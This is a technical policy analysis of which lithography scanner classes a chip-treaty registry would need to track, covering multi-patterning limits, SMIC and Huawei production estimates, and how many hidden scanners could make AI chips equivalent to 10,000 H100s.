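Suppose only half of the AI fabs use EUV and the rest rely on immersion. Finding no EUV scanner then lowers the chance that a fab is an AI fab from 2% to about 1.1%. These figures are invented, but they show why inspectors couldn't clear a fab just because it had no EUV scanner.

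A fab's mix of machines can be more informative than any single machine. A fab that makes 7 nm chips without EUV runs each wafer through its immersion scanners many more times than a 28 nm fab does. Graphien says that the most demanding 7 nm layers need three or four passes. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute put the total at more than 80 lithography steps and say that about a dozen critical layers need two or four times as many exposures without EUV. They estimate that Chinese fabs spend 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with its best EUV machines.

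An inspector who knew a fab's monthly wafer output could check whether it had too many immersion scanners for the chips it claimed to make. The fab wouldn't have to register its KrF and i-line machines for this, though counting them would help cross-check the claim. A large output of car chips, for example, needs many of these older machines and few immersion scanners.

### Printing coarse layers on better machines

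Tracking KrF and i-line machines may reveal little, and restricting them usually wouldn't block production either. A secret fab could usually print the same layers on a scanner made for finer patterns, because such a scanner can also print coarse ones.

Fabs already replace older machines with newer ones when it is profitable. TSMC says in its 2020 annual report that its 6 nm process replaces some conventional immersion layers with EUV layers, while keeping design rules compatible with 7 nm. The aim was better yield and faster production. According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update*, each affected layer then needed one mask instead of two to four. The change saved steps because those layers had needed multi-patterning. A coarse layer already needs only one exposure, so moving it to a better machine saves no steps and uses up expensive capacity.

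The i-line class is the easiest to do without, because KrF machines have finer resolution and the newest ones are nearly twice as fast. At ASML's average prices, each wafer per hour of capacity costs about €27,000 with i-line machines and €33,000 with KrF. Even if a new KrF scanner costs much more than the average, the extra cost is minor for a state trying to build AI chips in secret.

Replacing KrF and dry ArF with immersion would be more expensive. The table gives rough estimates of the output a fab would keep if it used its immersion or EUV scanners, without adding more, for layers that older machines normally print. The estimates are based on 87 masks for 7 nm and 75 for 5 nm, including 14 EUV masks. They also assume that immersion normally prints most layers, as Tom's Hardware claims, and that every layer takes the same time to expose.

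| Fab | Exposures per wafer on the chosen class, normally | Exposures after the change | Output left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm without EUV, all layers on immersion | At least 44 | 87 | At least half |
| 5 nm, all DUV layers on immersion | At least 38 | 61 | At least 62% |
| 5 nm, all layers on EUV | 14 | 75 | 19% |

If immersion normally prints only 25 of the 5 nm fab's layers, the figure in the second row falls to 41%. The fab could keep producing chips, but it would need more than twice as many immersion scanners to maintain its original output.

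A fab would also need new masks and resists for the layers it moved, and its engineers would have to adjust the process. Thick resist is harder to expose with a wide lens aperture because the image stays sharp over a smaller depth. Graphien notes that software can reduce the aperture on an immersion scanner, which would help. Printing implant layers on EUV would be more awkward because the fab would need a separate film to stop the ions. An EUV-only fab is best seen as a theoretical limit, but a fab using only immersion and EUV looks practical, though wasteful.

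Keeping older machines out of secret fabs would give the treaty some leverage. If the registry covered every class of tool and a secret fab had only a few stolen immersion scanners, those scanners could produce perhaps half as many 7 nm wafers as they could alongside KrF and i-line machines. To maintain its output, a state would have to hide about twice as many immersion scanners. But this assumes that the treaty could keep cheap, common machines out of the fab, including ones the state made itself. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* (2023) says that SMEE had already shipped working i-line machines. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, thought the company could take a significant share of the market for both i-line and KrF machines.

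## How fine a pattern each tool class can print

An EUV-only registry makes sense only if no other class of tool can make patterns as fine. None can in a single exposure, where the next best class, immersion ArF, is limited to a pitch of 76 nm. But fabs can make much finer patterns by combining exposures and sidewall films. Which older classes belong in the registry therefore depends on how fine a pattern each can make with these methods.

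### Splitting one layer between masks

The most direct method divides a layer's pattern between two masks. To make wires at a 40 nm pitch on an immersion scanner, a fab would:

1. Assign alternate wires to masks A and B, so that the wires on each mask are 80 nm apart.
2. Coat the wafer with a durable film and a layer of resist, expose mask A, and etch its lines into the film.
3. Apply fresh resist, expose mask B so that its lines fall midway between the first set, and etch those into the same film.
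4. Use the finished film as a stencil to etch all the wires into the layer beneath.

Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch. It works for bends and holes as well as straight lines, and adding masks makes the pattern finer. With four masks, an immersion scanner could in theory print a pitch of 19 nm.

In practice, overlay error, the misalignment between masks, limits the method sooner. If mask B is misaligned by 3 nm, the 20 nm gaps on either side of each wire become 17 nm and 23 nm. Each additional mask adds its own error. Chris Mack, co-founder of the semiconductor firm Fractilia, says in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that with four masks, overlay errors and process variations start to accumulate.

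### Multiplying lines with sidewall films

Self-aligned double patterning makes two lines out of each printed one, without a second exposure that has to line up with the first:

1. The fab prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at twice the final pitch.
2. It deposits a thin film of even thickness over everything, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sidewalls.
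4. It removes the mandrels. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, so there are now twice as many lines at half the pitch.
5. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer beneath.

For quadruple patterning, the fab uses the walls from step 4 as new mandrels and repeats steps 2 to 4. Each printed line becomes four, so mandrels at a 160 nm pitch produce lines at a 40 nm pitch. A third round could halve the pitch again, but SemiAnalysis considers quadruple patterning the economic limit for a DUV machine.

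The Chinese chipmaker SMIC appears to have used this method to make the Kirin 9030, a phone processor for Huawei. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, examined cross-sections of the chip under an electron microscope. They infer that SMIC printed a single pattern at a 128 nm pitch and multiplied it into a grid of transistor fins about 32 nm apart.

When quadruple patterning uses sidewall films, one exposure produces all the lines, and their spacing depends on the width of the mandrels and the thickness of the films. This corrects a 2023 SemiAnalysis article, which said that quadruple patterning means aligning four layers of lithography. That description fits a layer split between four masks. With sidewall films, errors in mandrel width or film thickness make the lines uneven. In the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner, also of SemiAnalysis, found that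 the finest wires alternate between widths of roughly 21.5 and 24 nm.

Overlay matters again when the fab cuts the lines. The films form closed loops around the mandrels, and the lines are continuous, so the fab needs at least one more mask to divide them into separate wires. A cut has to cover one line completely without touching its neighbours. If lines and gaps are equally wide, the cut can be misplaced by at most a quarter of the pitch, which is 7 nm at a 28 nm pitch, 10 nm at 40 nm and 16 nm at 64 nm.

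ASML's overlay figures are 1.3 nm for immersion, under 4.5 nm for dry ArF and 6 nm for KrF. At those three pitches, overlay would use up about 20% of the margin with immersion, up to 45% with dry ArF and 40% with KrF. This comparison is rough. The rest of the margin has to cover errors in the size of the cut and the position of the line. Fabs can make cutting easier by alternating lines of two materials and using an etch that removes only one of them. The cut can then overlap a neighbouring line without damaging it, which triples the margin.

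### The pitch limit of each class

In 2023, SemiAnalysis calculated which classes could make the finest wires of several TSMC nodes by quadruple patterning. The sums are easy to repeat. The mandrels have four times the final pitch, so the feature the scanner must print, half the mandrel pitch, is twice the final pitch. Putting that into the Rayleigh formula gives:

k1 = 2 × final pitch × numerical aperture / wavelength

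For immersion ArF and a 28 nm pitch, k1 is 2 × 28 × 1.35 / 193, or 0.39, which is above the physical limit of 0.25. The first four columns of the table reproduce the SemiAnalysis calculation, except in the i-line row. The last two show how fine a pattern quadruple patterning could print, calculated first at the resolution ASML quotes for each class and then at the physical limit.

| Tool class and NA | Pitch tested | TSMC node with that pitch | k1 needed | Finest pitch at ASML's resolution | Finest pitch at k1 = 0.25 |
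|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion ArF, 1.35 | 28 nm | 5 nm | 0.39 | 19 nm | 18 nm |
| Dry ArF, 0.93 | 40 nm | 7 nm | 0.385 | 32.5 nm | 26 nm |
| KrF, 0.93 | 64 nm | 16 nm and 12 nm | 0.48 | Not calculated | 33 nm |
| KrF, 0.80 | 64 nm | 16 nm and 12 nm | 0.41 | 55 nm | 39 nm |
| i-line, 0.65 | None | None | None | 110 nm | 70 nm |

The pitches of 28, 40 and 64 nm are those of the nodes that SemiAnalysis chose to test, not the limits of the three classes. A k1 of about 0.4 leaves room to print finer patterns, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT already does. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT hits 12nm-class DRAM milestone*, CXMT is using quadruple patterning to mass-produce memory whose transistor regions have a pitch of 23.9 nm. On an immersion scanner, that requires a k1 of 0.33.

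At ASML's quoted resolution, dry ArF could also print the mandrels for lines at a 32.5 nm pitch, the pitch of the finest wires in the Kirin 9030. A KrF machine with the best lens could in theory make the 40 nm-pitch lines of a 7 nm chip at a k1 of 0.30, which is less demanding than the 0.27 at which immersion scanners routinely work. Only i-line is clearly too coarse for advanced chips. Even at the physical limit, quadruple patterning on an i-line machine reaches only a 70 nm pitch, which is too wide for the finest wires of a 16 nm chip.

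A fab has to print parallel lines, cut them, and connect them to the layers above and below. If a chip needed only the lines, the registry would have to cover every tool class down to KrF.

### Contacts and vias

Contact and via holes on a logic chip follow no regular pattern, so a fab can't multiply them with sidewall films as it does lines. It has to print each hole, and two holes on the same mask can't be closer together than the scanner's single-exposure pitch. That pitch is about 80 nm for immersion, when the illumination doesn't favour lines in one direction, and 130 nm for dry ArF.

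On a square grid with a possible contact every 40 nm, each immersion mask can hold every second site in both directions, since those are 80 nm apart. Covering the grid therefore takes 2 × 2 = 4 masks. With dry ArF, even every third site is too close, at 120 nm, so nine masks aren't enough. With the holes on each mask staggered diagonally, ten masks space them 126 nm apart, just under the machine's minimum, and twelve space them 144 nm apart. Dry ArF therefore takes 10 to 12 masks for the same contact layer, and KrF would take about 30.

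Real chips are slightly easier to print because their contacts are further apart in one direction. Ahmad and Wagner measured gates 57 nm apart on both SMIC's newest process and TSMC's 6 nm process. On a grid of 57 by 40 nm, dry ArF needs eight masks, while immersion still needs four. Designers can also leave neighbouring sites empty, which saves masks but makes the chip larger. But holes are harder to print than lines near the limit of a scanner's resolution, so a fab might need more masks than the spacing alone would require. The immersion figure at least matches industry experience, since Graphien says the most demanding 7 nm layers need three or four passes.

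With twelve masks, overlay becomes a serious problem because two neighbouring contacts usually come from different exposures. If each is misplaced by 4.5 nm toward the other, a 20 nm gap between them shrinks by 9 nm, or almost half. With an immersion scanner's overlay error of 1.3 nm, the gap shrinks by 2.6 nm in the same worst case.

### What fabs have made without EUV

Several companies have made 7 nm-class chips on immersion scanners, and SMIC has gone somewhat further.

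| Process | Finest wire pitch | Best scanner used | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 7 nm | 40 nm | Immersion | Mass production from 2018 |
| Intel 10 nm | 36 nm | Immersion | Mass production from 2019 |
| SMIC N+2 (7 nm class) | About 40 nm | Immersion | In phones from 2023 |
| SMIC N+3 (between 7 and 5 nm) | 32.5 nm | Immersion | In phones from 2025 |
| TSMC 5 nm, for comparison | 28–30 nm | EUV | Mass production from 2020 |
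| Any 7 nm-class process on dry ArF | None | None | No public example |
| Any 14 nm-class process on KrF | None | None | No public example |

The TSMC dates come from AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. TSMC's first 7 nm generation, which was used to make the A100, remains the best evidence against an EUV-only registry. Intel had much more trouble making wires that were only slightly finer. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* calls Intel's 10 nm launch disastrous and treats it as a warning about the cost and yield of heavy multi-patterning.

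SMIC's progress is more relevant to a treaty because SMIC works under export controls. It was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and its second version, N+2, went into Huawei's phones a year later. The Kirin 9030 uses the third version, N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies N+3 from the chip's structure and dimensions, but finds it significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

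Ahmad and Wagner measured SMIC's best process, N+3, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's 6 nm process, which uses some EUV, has 107.7 million, and they put TSMC's 5 nm process, which is used to make the H100, at about 138 million. N+3 is therefore about 18% less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, so calling it "5 nm-class" is generous.

SMIC makes its finest wires from mandrels with a pitch of 130 nm, which is far from the optical limit and easy for an immersion scanner to print, at a k1 of 0.45. The next two wiring levels, at pitches of 38 and 40 nm, appear to use double patterning from mandrels at 76 and 80 nm, about the finest pitch the scanner can print. Much of the rise in density came from rearranging the transistors. For example, SMIC gives each one only two fins and places the contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, where it takes up less room.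 Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026) notes that such techniques raise cost and complexity, risk lower yield and restrict what designers can do.

Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could go further, to an N+4 process that would match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, with shorter rows of transistors and quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring level. They consider each change plausible on its own but say the combination would make N+4 harder to achieve than N+3 was. They also report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group at the Chinese government's direction. The know-how for making such chips without EUV is therefore spreading beyond one company, and a registry cannot reverse that spread.

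Claims about 3 nm are much weaker. *Китай приблизился к созданию 3-нм микросхем на старых DUV-литографах* (Jin, 2026), a news item on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences has made a new type of transistor with DUV equipment and claims it could perform like a 3 nm one. The transistor's gate wraps around the channel, which reduces leakage. This is a laboratory result, and it does not solve the problem of wiring such transistors together.

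Huawei is trying to gain density another way, by stacking one layer of logic on top of another. In *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the company says its first stacked phone chip is in mass production and has 53.5% more transistors in a given area. Nobody outside Huawei appears to have confirmed the number. Stacking does not make the pattern finer, and it puts more silicon into each chip, so the fab has to process more wafer area for every chip it sells.

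### Cost and yield

Multi-patterning raises the price of a wafer only modestly. Mack told Tom's Hardware that, by the industry's rule of thumb, one EUV exposure costs about as much as three immersion exposures, so EUV is cheaper once it replaces four. Each EUV mask in TSMC's 5 nm process replaced about four immersion masks, so by that rule, going back to immersion would raise the exposure cost of those layers by about a third. SemiAnalysis calculated that doubling the lithography cost of a 14 nm-class process would add only about 19% to the price of a wafer.

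Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is a bigger problem because losses multiply, so a process that works with a few extra masks can fail with many. If each additional exposure spoiled a hypothetical 1% of the chips, 82% would still work after 20 additional exposures, but only 45% would after 80.

Defects ruin a larger share of AI processors than of phone chips because AI processors have larger dies. The Kirin 9030, a phone chip, measures about 140 mm², while the die of the H100, an AI processor, measures 814 mm². In the simplest model, where defects land at random and a single one ruins a chip, a process that produced 70% good dies at the Kirin's size would produce only 13% at the H100's. Designers can recover some of the loss by including spare circuits or joining several smaller dies.

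SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute cite estimates that its 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. They don't give the chip size for that yield or say whether the process is N+3, which Huawei now uses. Tom's Hardware reports on N+3, and a TechInsights analyst expects it to have serious yield problems because of its tight wire pitch, but gives no number.

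If the extra 40–50% is the cost per wafer, and 80% of TSMC's chips work, each working SMIC chip would cost nearly six times as much as a TSMC one. Few companies could sell chips at that cost, but a state that wanted 10,000 AI chips in secret could afford them. Mack doubts that 3 nm or 2 nm chips would be "economically viable without EUV", but this is also a weak guide for treaty drafters because it concerns what chipmakers can sell at a profit.

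SMIC's chips are also less efficient. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5. They attribute the gap to both SMIC's process and Huawei's core designs, so lithography explains only part of it. A similarly inefficient AI chip would count as only a fraction of an H100.

Memory makers have had an easier time, partly because their chips have a repetitive pattern. According to Tom's Hardware, Micron also designed its products around multi-patterning, and its 1-alpha generation competed with rivals' EUV-made memory. But Morgan Stanley estimates that CXMT gets only about a third as many bits from each wafer as its Western competitors, though it attributes only a third of the shortfall to the older process.

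### Could dry ArF or KrF do the same?

No fab whose best scanner is dry ArF has publicly shown 7 nm-class chips, and no fab whose best scanner is KrF has publicly shown 14 nm-class chips. The nearest precedent for dry ArF is Intel's 45 nm process of 2007, which had a gate pitch of 160 nm, four times the wire pitch of a 7 nm chip.

This absence is weak evidence that it can't be done. TSMC, Intel and SMIC all had immersion scanners, so they had no reason to try the harder route, but a state that lost access to immersion scanners would. Dry scanners are also easier to build. The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate that China will have immersion scanners fit for large-scale 7 nm production around the mid-2030s, while the Chinese toolmaker SMEE already sells a dry scanner rated for 90 nm.

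It is unclear how widely fabs use SMEE's machines. The AI Futures Project describes sales of the 90 nm system as negligible. But in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, SMEE says that several of its dry scanners have processed more than 10 million wafers in total on the production lines of leading Chinese logic and memory makers. The two accounts are compatible, because a few machines could reach that total. A scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 92% of the time exposes about 1.6 million a year, so if SMEE counts a wafer each time it passes through a scanner, six machines could reach 10 million in about a year. SMEE doesn't say which light source the machines use, and it makes no claim about 7 nm.

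Scanner prices wouldn't stop a state from trying to make 7 nm chips with dry ArF. At ASML's average prices and rated speeds, each wafer per hour of capacity costs about €90,000 with dry ArF and €270,000 with immersion. Twelve dry exposures need about €1.1 million of scanner capacity, the same as four immersion exposures. But each exposure also needs its own mask, a fresh coat of resist and usually another etch, and each pattern is placed with its own error. A 7 nm chip has about a dozen critical layers, so the extra steps could run to dozens per wafer. Immersion is a proven route to 7 nm, while dry ArF is best treated as a possible one with a severe and unmeasured loss of yield.

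KrF is at a similar disadvantage at 14 nm, where a 64 nm contact grid takes two masks with immersion and about twelve with KrF. The resulting chips would also be much slower. TSMC made Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from 2017, on its 12 nm process, which has the same 64 nm wire pitch. The V100 has about an eighth of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so a hidden KrF fab that managed to copy it would have to make about 80,000 chips to reach the lower threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

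## How many AI chips a given number of tools can make

A hidden group of scanners matters to a treaty only if it can make a dangerous number of chips before other states find it. A simple chain of multiplication gives a scanner's yearly output:

H100-equivalents per year = wafers per hour × working hours ÷ exposures per wafer × good dies per wafer × H100-equivalents per die

"Exposures per wafer" counts only exposures for the layers that this class of scanner prints. A scanner that prints 14 layers of a chip exposes each wafer 14 times.

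### From rated speed to finished processors

The first example is one EUV scanner printing the roughly 14 EUV layers of an H100 processor. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 63 complete H100 dies. Nvidia sells H100s with some processing blocks switched off, so it can use many dies with small defects. The example assumes that 40 of the 63 are usable.

The second example is one immersion scanner in a 7 nm-class fab without EUV, where each wafer needs at least 44 immersion exposures. It prints processor dies for the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² and roughly half the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so each die is worth about 0.25 H100s. A wafer holds about 143 dies. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect density, 35% of the 400 mm² dies would work,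 or about 50 per wafer.

| Step | One EUV scanner, 5 nm | One immersion scanner, 7 nm class |
|---|---|---|
| Rated wafers per hour | 220 | 275 |
| Hours per year at 90% uptime | 7,884 | 7,884 |
| Exposures per wafer | 14 | 44 |
| Finished wafers per year | 124,000 | 49,000 |
| Good dies per wafer | 40 | 50 |
| H100-equivalents per die | 1 | 0.25 |
| H100-equivalents per year | 5 million | 620,000 |

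At these rates, the EUV scanner would print processors equivalent to 10,000 H100s in 18 hours and 100,000 in about a week. The immersion scanner would take six days for 10,000 and two months for 100,000.

Die size strongly affects the second result. Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies of about 665 mm². At the same defect density, only 14 of these dies per wafer would work, and Epoch AI's production figures imply that each provides about 0.4 H100-equivalents. A wafer of 910C dies would therefore yield under 6 H100-equivalents, compared with more than 12 for the smaller dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank its dies for this reason.

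### Why real fabs get less from each scanner

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis assumes a much lower EUV speed than the table's 198 exposures an hour. He estimates that a scanner processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which averages 68 exposures an hour. ASML's planning rule, which the website Live in the Future dates to 2018, is that one EUV scanner supports about 45,000 wafer starts a month for a single layer, or 62 exposures an hour. This is close to Patel's figure, although scanners have become faster since 2018.

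World production suggests a higher average. Harchandani's figures for 2025 are 0.7 million advanced logic wafers a month with about 20 EUV exposures each, and 1.7 million DRAM wafers a month with about five each, which makes 22.5 million exposures a month. Dylan Patel puts the number of EUV scanners in use at 250 to 300, so each would average 100 to 125 exposures an hour, about half the rated speed. New machines take time to reach that rate. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reports that fabs put 2.5 million wafers through EUV in 2019 and had 38 machines of the main model by the middle of that year. That is fewer than 10 wafers an hour for each machine, and a secret fab could start just as slowly.

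The best available guide for immersion scanners is an estimate, not a count from a working fab. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2023 that SMIC had over a hundred DUV scanners, which could support well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. That is roughly one scanner per 1,000 monthly wafer starts, or about 60 exposures an hour per scanner if all of them are immersion machines. DUV also includes dry ArF and KrF, so the number of immersion scanners needed is probably lower.

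| | EUV, rated speed | EUV, ASML's rule | Immersion, rated speed | Immersion, SemiAnalysis ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners per 1,000 monthly wafer starts | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.24 | About 1 |
| H100-equivalents per month from one scanner | 413,000 | 129,000 | 51,000 | 12,500 |
| Time to make 10,000 | 18 hours | 2.4 days | 6 days | 24 days |
| Time to make 100,000 | 7 days | 24 days | 2 months | 8 months |

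A scanner's rated speed assumes that wafers arrive continuously and that the resist needs little light. In a fab, each wafer leaves the scanner after every exposure for etching, deposition and cleaning, and usually doesn't return for a day or more. Wafers arrive unevenly, so managers keep spare capacity to prevent queues. The scanner also has to change masks, run test wafers and repeat failed exposures. Fabs often send all of a wafer's critical layers to the same scanner to keep the overlay error small, which makes it harder to spread the work evenly across scanners.

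Making memory with EUV adds to the scanner time needed. Dylan Patel calculates that the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre of Nvidia's Rubin processors need 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. The 3 nm wafers take 1.1 million EUV exposures and the rest take another 0.9 million, so about 3.5 scanners could make them all in a year. A state that used EUV for its memory as well as its processors would need roughly twice as much scanner time as the table gives.

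Even the corrected times are short compared with the time a secret fab needs for everything else. A wafer can take up to six months to go through a fab, however few wafers the scanner has to expose. Besides the EUV scanner, the fab needs immersion scanners for the coarser layers and hundreds of other machines.

Even if only 5% of the Ascend dies worked, a wafer would provide 1.8 H100-equivalents. At that yield, one immersion scanner could make 10,000 H100-equivalents in five and a half months, and ten scanners could make 100,000 in the same time. A hidden group of either EUV or immersion tools could therefore easily make a dangerous number of chips, so a registry has to detect when even a few machines go missing.

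A given number of EUV scanners should also be able to make more chips in future. ASML expects a brighter light source to raise the scanners' rated speed from 220 to 330 wafers an hour by about 2030, according to FinalBoss' *ASML's 1,000W EUV claim could lift wafers/hour by ~50%*.

### The estimate of several million wafers

In April 2026, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) estimated that the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024 could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts. AEI doesn't state a period, but its scanner figures are annual, so it presumably means per year.

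AEI estimates the number of machines by assigning China 70% of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML sold worldwide in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports a similar estimate from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, but warns that nobody can reconstruct that estimate from ASML's accounts.

AEI then gives each scanner a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million wafer passes a year, or 275 wafers an hour with no downtime. At that rate, ninety machines could make 216 million passes a year. AEI's step counts imply roughly 100 passes per wafer, though some of those would normally run on cheaper machines.

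| Assumptions for 90 scanners | Wafers per year |
|---|---|
| No downtime, 44 immersion passes per wafer | 4.9 million |
| No downtime, all 100 passes on immersion | 2.2 million |
| 90% uptime, 44 immersion passes | 4.4 million |
| One scanner per 1,000 monthly starts | 1.1 million |
| The same, with a third of the scanners making 7 nm logic | 360,000 |

AEI's figure can therefore be reproduced, but only if the scanners run at their theoretical maximum. A realistic ratio cuts it to about 1.1 million. The last row uses an invented share to account for Chinese memory makers and 28 nm fabs, which also buy these scanners.

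Estimates of China's actual capacity are lower still. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below will be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, or 540,000 to 960,000 a year. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a more cautious estimate from the bank UBS that all of China has 30,000 to 50,000 wafer starts a month at 28 nm and below, and infers that 7 nm capacity is considerably smaller.

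These lower numbers are based on how companies use their scanners today, but treaty drafters also have to consider how a government might use them if it decided to cheat. If China moved scanners from memory and 28 nm production to 7 nm logic, its output could rise towards AEI's range, though it would also need suitable etching and deposition machines and trained engineers.

### What Huawei's output reveals

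These estimates are hard to check against Huawei's sales of Ascend chips because the published figures mix finished chips with dies, and the 910C and 950 each contain two processor dies.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, finished chips | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, using only Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI, finished chips | Not given | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
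| Bloomberg, dies | Not given | Up to 1 million | About 1.6 million |

The Bloomberg figures, which appear in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, come from unnamed people and are hard to reconcile with the other figures. Patel and colleagues count 653,000 of the 2025 chips as 910Cs, which alone would contain 1.3 million dies.

We can learn little about how many dies SMIC could make from sales of Huawei's Ascend chips up to 2025. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. By their counts, all the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 would contain at most about 2.2 million dies. Although SMIC did make some of those dies, the TSMC stock could have supplied every one, even with some losses in packaging.

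Huawei's plans for 2026 are a better test because the company depends more on SMIC. Making 1.6 million dies would take 32,000 wafers if all were for the 950, at 50 good dies per wafer, or about 114,000 if all were for the 910C, at 14 per wafer. Even the higher figure is about a tenth of the 1.1 million wafers that 90 scanners could realistically process. So AEI is right that these machines can supply far more processors than Huawei plans to sell, even if AEI's wafer estimate is several times too high.

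Patel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They say Huawei needs at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". They probably meant "per year", since 20,000 wafers would produce only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every die worked.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is about five times higher, at 1.5 million chips, because half of them use slower, non-HBM memory and most of the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

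The HBM shortage would barely constrain a small secret programme. Matching the processing power of 10,000 H100s takes about 12,700 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight HBM stacks, so the programme would need roughly 100,000 stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million.

Epoch AI converts Huawei's 2026 output into 880,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, Huawei makes 10,000 about every four days, so hiding about 1% of a year's output would reach the lower yardstick of 10,000. For immersion fabs, under-reporting by a declared plant may therefore be as serious a problem as a secret plant.

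### Computing per wafer at older nodes

Companies made AI chips before 7 nm processes existed, and those chips are a starting point for estimating what older scanners could do. The table uses Google and Nvidia's published peak speeds, die sizes and power ratings. It compares Google's TPU with the H100 at 8-bit precision, and most of the other chips at 16-bit. The M40 has no faster 16-bit mode, so its figure is for 32-bit arithmetic. A TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second. The wafer figures assume the same share of good dies as for the H100.

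| Chip | Process | Die area | Peak TFLOPS | H100-equivalents per chip | Per wafer | Per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia M40 | 28 nm | 601 mm² | 7 | 0.007 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Google's first TPU | 28 nm | 331 mm² | 92 | 0.046 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia P100 | 16 nm | 610 mm² | 21 | 0.021 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 815 mm² | 125 | 0.13 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 826 mm² | 312 | 0.32 | 12.6 | 0.8 |
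| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm generation | 814 mm² | 989 | 1 | 40 | 1.4 |

A wafer of V100s provides one-eighth as much computing as a wafer of H100s, and a third to a quarter as much per watt. The older manufacturing process is only part of the reason. The V100's 12 nm process is a refinement of the 16 nm process used for the P100, yet a V100 wafer provides four times as much computing as a P100 wafer, largely because Nvidia added circuits that multiply matrices, the main operation in AI models.

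The two 28 nm chips differ even more. Google's first TPU (tensor processing unit) could only run models already trained on other chips, using 8-bit integers. Nvidia designed the M40 as a more general processor. A wafer of TPUs had about 13 times the rated computing power of a wafer of M40s.

### A hidden programme at 28 or 65 nm

A state working at 28 nm today could design a training chip around matrix circuits like the V100's instead of copying the M40. We assume this chip would have the V100's size and power rating but half its speed, because a 28 nm process fits about half as many transistors into the same area. At 65 nm, we assume computing falls by a further factor of five per wafer and three per watt. These are rough scaling assumptions, since nobody has built such chips for modern AI.

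The last column of the next table assumes 45 exposures per wafer at 28 nm and 35 at 65 nm. It also assumes 60 exposures an hour, as in the SemiAnalysis estimate. A scanner-year is one year of work by one machine of any class.

| Programme to make 10,000 H100-equivalents | Wafers | Chips | Power for the chips alone | Scanner-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm, copy of Google's first TPU | 1,900 | 215,000 | 16 MW | 0.2 |
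| 28 nm, modern training chip | 4,000 | 160,000 | 47 MW | 0.3 |
| 28 nm, copy of the M40 | 25,000 | 1.4 million | 350 MW | 2 |
| 65 nm, modern training chip | 20,000 | 790,000 | 140 MW | 1.3 |

For 100,000 H100-equivalents, every number is ten times larger. A 65 nm programme would need 200,000 wafers and 1.4 gigawatts, but only about 13 scanners working for a year. A fab needs several classes of scanner, so the smallest programmes would own more scanners than their workload requires.

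Older scanners therefore matter because a dozen of them could print enough chips, not because of their combined output. To prevent such production, a registry would have to detect a dozen machines disappearing from a worldwide population of thousands, many of them second-hand.

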